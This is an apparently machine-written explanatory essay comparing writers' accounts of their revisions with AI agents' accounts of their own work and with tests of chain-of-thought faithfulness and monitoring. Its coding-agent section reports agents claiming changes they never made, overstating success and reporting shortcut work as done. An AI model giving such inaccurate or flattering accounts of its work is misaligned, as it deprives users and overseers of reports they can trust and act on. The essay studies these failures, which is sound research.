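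A developer might also give a wrong answer in good faith, since Anthropic's error affected three models. Redwood Research suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught it. If the error affected 8% of samples, the chance of missing it would be about 0.02%. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

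To detect rare errors, Redwood Research proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a training episode and checks whether the grade changes. A developer could run this test on a very large number of episodes and publish the result, which would be better evidence than the developer's assurance that it doesn't train on reasoning.

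## Checking a drafting history against other evidence

A drafting history can mislead even when nobody has faked it, so writing researchers often combine a keystroke log with other evidence. Some add an eye-tracker, which records where the writer is looking. Others ask the writer to think aloud, or use stimulated recall, in which the writer watches a replay of the session and reports what they were thinking. An eye-tracker could show whether the writer of "This was" looked back at the previous sentence during the 1.2-second gap. Only the writer could say whether they were checking its tense, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much to trust such answers.

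### Whether people know why they did something

The best-known argument for doubt is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them.

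In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, saying instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

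Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a judgement often don't consult a memory of making it. They pick a cause that seems plausible, and are right when the real cause is plausible too. The experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected mistakes. But they do give anyone who interviews writers a reason to doubt the explanations they hear. A writer who says she changed "is" to "was" because the event was over may remember thinking so, or may be giving a reason that seems plausible to her now.

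Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the problem was the questions. People can usually report what they are attending to, and saying it aloud takes little extra work, even if they have to put a mental picture into words. Explaining it can take more work, because they may have to come up with an explanation they had never thought about. The shoppers had presumably paid no attention to the position of the stockings, so asking for their reasons invited them to guess.

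Nisbett and Wilson discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, as do Ericsson and Simon. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even when he pressed them. Nisbett and Wilson add that people who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't remember the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

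Although their titles suggest more disagreement, neither side expects people to report a cause they never noticed. Asking "What are you thinking?" is therefore safer than asking "Why did you do that?", though a reader of revisions wants the answer to the second question. Even answers to the safer question have gaps, since Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to stop talking when a task gets difficult and that well-practised steps leave nothing to report.

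In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, to find out whether talking changes people's performance. Thinking aloud did not detectably change it (the average correlation was −0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction, and suggests that asking a writer to justify each edit may change how the writer works. It doesn't show that think-aloud protocols are complete, because someone could solve a puzzle just as well while saying only half of their thoughts aloud. Thinking aloud may also be harder during writing than during most other tasks, because the writer has to produce two sets of words at once. Talking takes time, so a researcher can't safely compare the pauses in a think-aloud session with those in a silent one.

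### What writers said about their pauses and revisions

Stimulated recall doesn't interrupt the writing, but it relies on memory. In *Exploring Second Language Writers' Pausing and Revision Behaviors*, Révész, Michel and Lee (2019) combined it with a keystroke log and an eye-tracker. Thirty Mandarin speakers with advanced English had 40 minutes to write an essay on whether students should go abroad to university. Immediately afterwards, 12 of them watched a replay of their typing, with circles marking where they had looked. The researcher stopped the replay at pauses and revisions and asked them to report only what they had been thinking at the time.

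Révész and her colleagues sorted the comments using a model of writing similar to Flower and Hayes's. These are the numbers of comments about pauses of at least two seconds:

| Where the writer paused | Planning | Translating | Checking the text | Could not recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a word | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Between words | 49 | 83 | 6 | 8 | 146 |
| Between sentences | 25 | 15 | 17 | 6 | 63 |

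The writers mentioned planning more often than translating when they commented on pauses between sentences, and translating more often than planning when they commented on pauses between words. That fits the modest version of the first premise, that writers pause where they have more to decide. But the difference was small. Planning accounted for 40% of the comments about pauses between sentences and 34% of those about pauses between words. Someone who took every pause between sentences as a sign of planning would have been wrong more often than right.

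The size of a revision was more informative:

| What the writer revised | Planning | Translating | Could not recall | Total | Share about planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | 1 | 21 | 2 | 24 | 4% |
| One word | 7 | 87 | 16 | 110 | 6% |
| More than a word, less than a clause | 17 | 71 | 22 | 110 | 15% |
| A clause or more | 11 | 30 | 6 | 47 | 23% |
| A sentence or more | 7 | 12 | 5 | 24 | 29% |

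These writers were more likely to mention planning when they made larger revisions, but even when they revised whole sentences, they talked more about wording than planning. A writer who replaces a whole sentence may therefore not have changed their mind about the content. People writing in their first language might talk less about wording.

The comments cover pauses between sentences far better than the short, frequent pauses within words, which went almost entirely unexplained. In the full group, the median writer paused 41 times within words, 83 times between words and six times between sentences. Twelve such writers would pause about 490 times within words and 70 times between sentences, yet the interviews produced only seven comments about pauses within words, compared with 63 about pauses between sentences.

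Eye-tracking filled some of the gaps. Writers made few revisions of a sentence or more. Before these, they most often looked back beyond the previous sentence, which suggests that they had been rereading. Before changing part of a word, the median writer was looking away from the screen 44% of the time. Révész and colleagues suspect that many were watching the keyboard, but the eye-tracker could not show where off the screen they were looking.

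The researchers mention memory loss as a limitation of the interviews. Writers may also rationalise after the fact, because the replay shows them their edits and lets them infer reasons for them. One writer explained a revision by saying that she hadn't noticed the tense at first, then "examined it again and put the past tense". She may well have remembered this, but a stranger would have given the same explanation after watching the replay.

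Another writer recalled seeing the word count approach 250 and realising that there might be room for only one more opinion. A stranger could hardly have worked that out from the typing, but an eye-tracker might confirm that the writer looked at the word counter. Ericsson and Simon recommend this kind of check. Someone who merely agrees that they solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but if they name a particular stage that fits the other evidence, they probably remember it.

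It is also reassuring that the writers sometimes admitted they couldn't remember. They did so in 6% of the comments about pauses and 16% of those about revisions, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have given a reason for almost everything.

### Coding agents' accounts of their changes

Reading a model's own account of what it did is the nearest thing to interviewing it. Coding agents routinely give such accounts in commit messages, pull request descriptions (a pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project), and final reports to the user. These accounts are easier to check than a writer's memories because the exact edits are recorded.

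Agents describe individual commits fairly well. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared messages by five agents and by people, mostly from the first half of 2025. They had a separate model write a message for each change, then measured how similar in meaning the original message was. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For summaries of whole pull requests, people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for agents. The agents' lead on commits may partly come from the method, since models might write in similar styles. Human messages are also a low standard for comparison. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 44% of commit messages left out either what had changed or why.

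In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) automatically scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests matched their code. They checked, for example, whether a description that mentioned tests came with changes to test files. They found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a sample they checked by hand, the score had missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. They also read 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. The most common fault, found in 45.4% of these, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made. Some of those claims may have been plans that the agent posted and never carried out, since they advise reviewers to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting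 to work on it".

Final reports appear to be much less accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real projects with the records of the work and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This is consistent with Gong and Pinna's lower figure because their team counted only clear mismatches across a whole description, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with a single false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues also checked claims about whether the work succeeded, which can't be verified from a list of changed files.

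Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted a problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. Anyone checking the edits would have found them real and might still have accepted the false report.

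Sometimes the revision history does expose the error. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the records showed that the final file differed from every version the agent had run.

Outright pretence may be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst two did so twice.

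Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But some omissions matter more than others, as when one agent reported "All tests pass" although every command it had run was a text search.

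Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences built from six types of action, then calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in the plan and in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, the plan contains the whole report and the log contains two-thirds of it. The drift score is the plan's share minus the log's, which is one-third. Scores rose as agents departed further from their plans.

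Some of that increase is built into the measure. The score can't be above zero unless the agent departs from the plan, because a log that contains every planned step in order also contains anything the report shares with the plan. The finding may still be right, but the correlation of 0.55 probably overstates it.

Not every model can be trusted to do this checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had one of Anthropic's smaller models judge whether the logs supported a sample of claims. It accepted 67% of them, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues got better results with GPT-6 Astra, which found 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them. With guidance based on the kinds of error they had catalogued, it found 87%, and about nine in ten of its objections were correct.

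None of these checks can confirm the reason for a change. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) describes a commit to the database software Apache Doris that removed one line of debugging code. The commit message correctly described the removal and included the claim that it made a byte count more accurate. Every automated method in the study classified the message as consistent with the change. But the developers had removed the line to fix a bug that appeared in neither the message nor the edit.

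### Running the model again

A person can write a sentence for the first time only once, which is why Nisbett and Wilson had to compare students who had learned a word pair with students who hadn't. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second answer "Tide", the pair probably accounts for about half of the first group's "Tide" answers, but nobody can tell which ones.

A researcher can restart a model from the same point as often as necessary, because earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The researcher can keep the text up to just before a "Wait", generate a hundred continuations, and count how many contain the same correction. If 95 do, the correction is a stable response to the earlier text. If only five do, the reader saw an unusual run. The count doesn't show why the model made the correction, but an explanation that fits only one run probably doesn't describe how the model usually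 behaves.

Repeated runs also make interventions easier to interpret. If a researcher deletes a correction, lets the model continue once, and gets a different answer, the deletion may have caused the change, or the answer may vary by chance. Suppose the model gives the new answer in 20% of runs with the correction and 60% without it. With 100 runs of each kind, the difference of 40 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points. With only ten of each, the margin is about 39, and the researcher could hardly be sure of any effect.

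Researchers can also remove the randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn that this doesn't guarantee identical output, so researchers need to check. In one experiment, Li and colleagues ran their model twice without altering anything and got identical text in every case, so they could attribute later changes to their intervention.

To restart an agent, the researcher has to restore its files as well as restart the model, and any web page or database the agent consulted may have changed. This is even harder for an outsider if the company withholds the reasoning or has since replaced the model.

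### Measuring activations

Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's activations, which they can't practically do with a person writing an essay. Li and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had examined 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether the reasoning trace contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

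But classifiers that read only the text did about as well as the probes. The researchers took their measurements while the model reread its own trace, so the probes may have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its verdict. When a probe finds "identifies a flaw" inside the model, it is easy to mistake that for confirmation that the trace was faithful.

Li and colleagues therefore also altered the activations, holding them at their average value along the direction the probe had used to detect that a flaw had been identified. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they used random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step was connected to the verdict, though the difference from random directions was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

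### Faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring

Next, Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor could judge the same model's security analyses. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury's rating matched the human one 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

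In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The trace may have accurately recorded the model's mistaken reasoning, but the jury didn't catch the mistake.

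The opposite happened in the team's experiment with an authority's opinion, where a monitor identified every changed answer although nobody could isolate the mechanism behind the changes. Li and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and usefulness for monitoring need separate evidence. They want researchers to list the links in their argument, from the model's computation to its trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict, and to mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed.

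For their own authority experiment, they mark the first link as unsupported, the second as assumed and the third as supported. A university could therefore use the monitor to flag answers like those they tested, but should not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Suppose an agent's trace usually contains several reversals before the agent deletes something it shouldn't. A supervisor could treat repeated reversals as a warning sign without knowing whether they contribute to the mistake. But the supervisor would need evidence about the cause to conclude that the agent deleted the file because of its third change of mind.

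### Whether faithfulness tests measure faithfulness

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that all existing measures of faithfulness are proxies, because nobody has an independent record of the model's underlying reasoning. The study examines how far the measures agree as a model's training changes, but it does not claim that any of them is valid. Several measures may agree because they share a mistaken assumption, just as people who label edits may.

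People can tell whether a trace is convincing, but *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that they can't meaningfully assess whether it reflects the interactions of billions of parameters.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how a measure can go wrong. It compared two models, using labels of what they put into words to predict which should score as more faithful, and then applied several measures that didn't use those labels. Every measure found a statistically significant difference, but one, meant to test whether the trace was necessary for the answer, ranked the models in the reverse of the predicted order. A researcher using only that measure would have had a clear result and drawn the opposite conclusion. The labels are also a proxy, because a model that openly mentions an influence may still misdescribe how it used it.

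Deletion tests can mislead whether or not the answer changes. If deleting a correction doesn't change the answer, the model may have recovered the information from another line, as Zhao and colleagues found when they altered numbers in traces. If the answer does change, the model may have depended on the correction, or the deletion may have made the remaining text confusing. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by also deleting an unimportant sentence of similar length from the same part of the trace. If that changes the answer just as often, the correction's content probably wasn't responsible.

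Planted hints give researchers a firmer test of a measure. If a hint reliably changes the answer, researchers know it mattered and can check whether the measure detects it. But they can plant only the influences they think of.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Imperfect tests can be useful in combination. In an invented example, a model compares the dates of two treaties, and its trace contains the line "Wait, that date is wrong". Suppose that rechecking a date affects the answer in half of such comparisons. When it does, a correction appears in the trace 80% of the time. When it doesn't, one still appears 60% of the time, because the model often writes such lines out of habit.

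Suppose rechecking matters in 100 of 200 cases. The reader sees a correction in 80 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 100. When the reader sees a correction, the probability that rechecking mattered is therefore 80 out of 140, or 57%, only slightly higher than the 50% the reader started with.

Now the researcher deletes the correction and lets the model continue. Suppose this changes the answer in 70% of cases where the correction mattered and 10% of cases where it didn't. That leaves 56 cases from the first group and 6 from the second, so the probability rises to 56 out of 62, or about 90%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

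$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} \times \frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 9.3$$

or a little over nine to one. If the deletion doesn't change the answer, the probability falls to 24 out of 78, or about 31%. The correction might still have mattered, since the test misses 30% of the real cases.

The deletion test helps much more than the visible correction because its results differ more between the two groups. Asking the model whether the correction mattered might help very little. If its answer was yes in 90% of cases where the correction had mattered and 85% of cases where it hadn't, a yes would raise the probability from 57% to only about 59%.

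Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose the researcher repeats the deletion test and gets the same result. Multiplying by seven again would give a probability of more than 98%. But if the six false alarms came from the confusing gap left by the deletion, the same gap would produce them again, and the probability would stay at about 90%. A different kind of test, such as changing the date but leaving the sentence in place, would add more evidence than a repeat.

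In practice, the 70% and the 10% would be the hardest numbers to obtain. To estimate them, the researcher would need a set of corrections already known to have mattered or not, and would probably have to create it by planting errors. The estimates might be wrong for corrections that the model makes unprompted.
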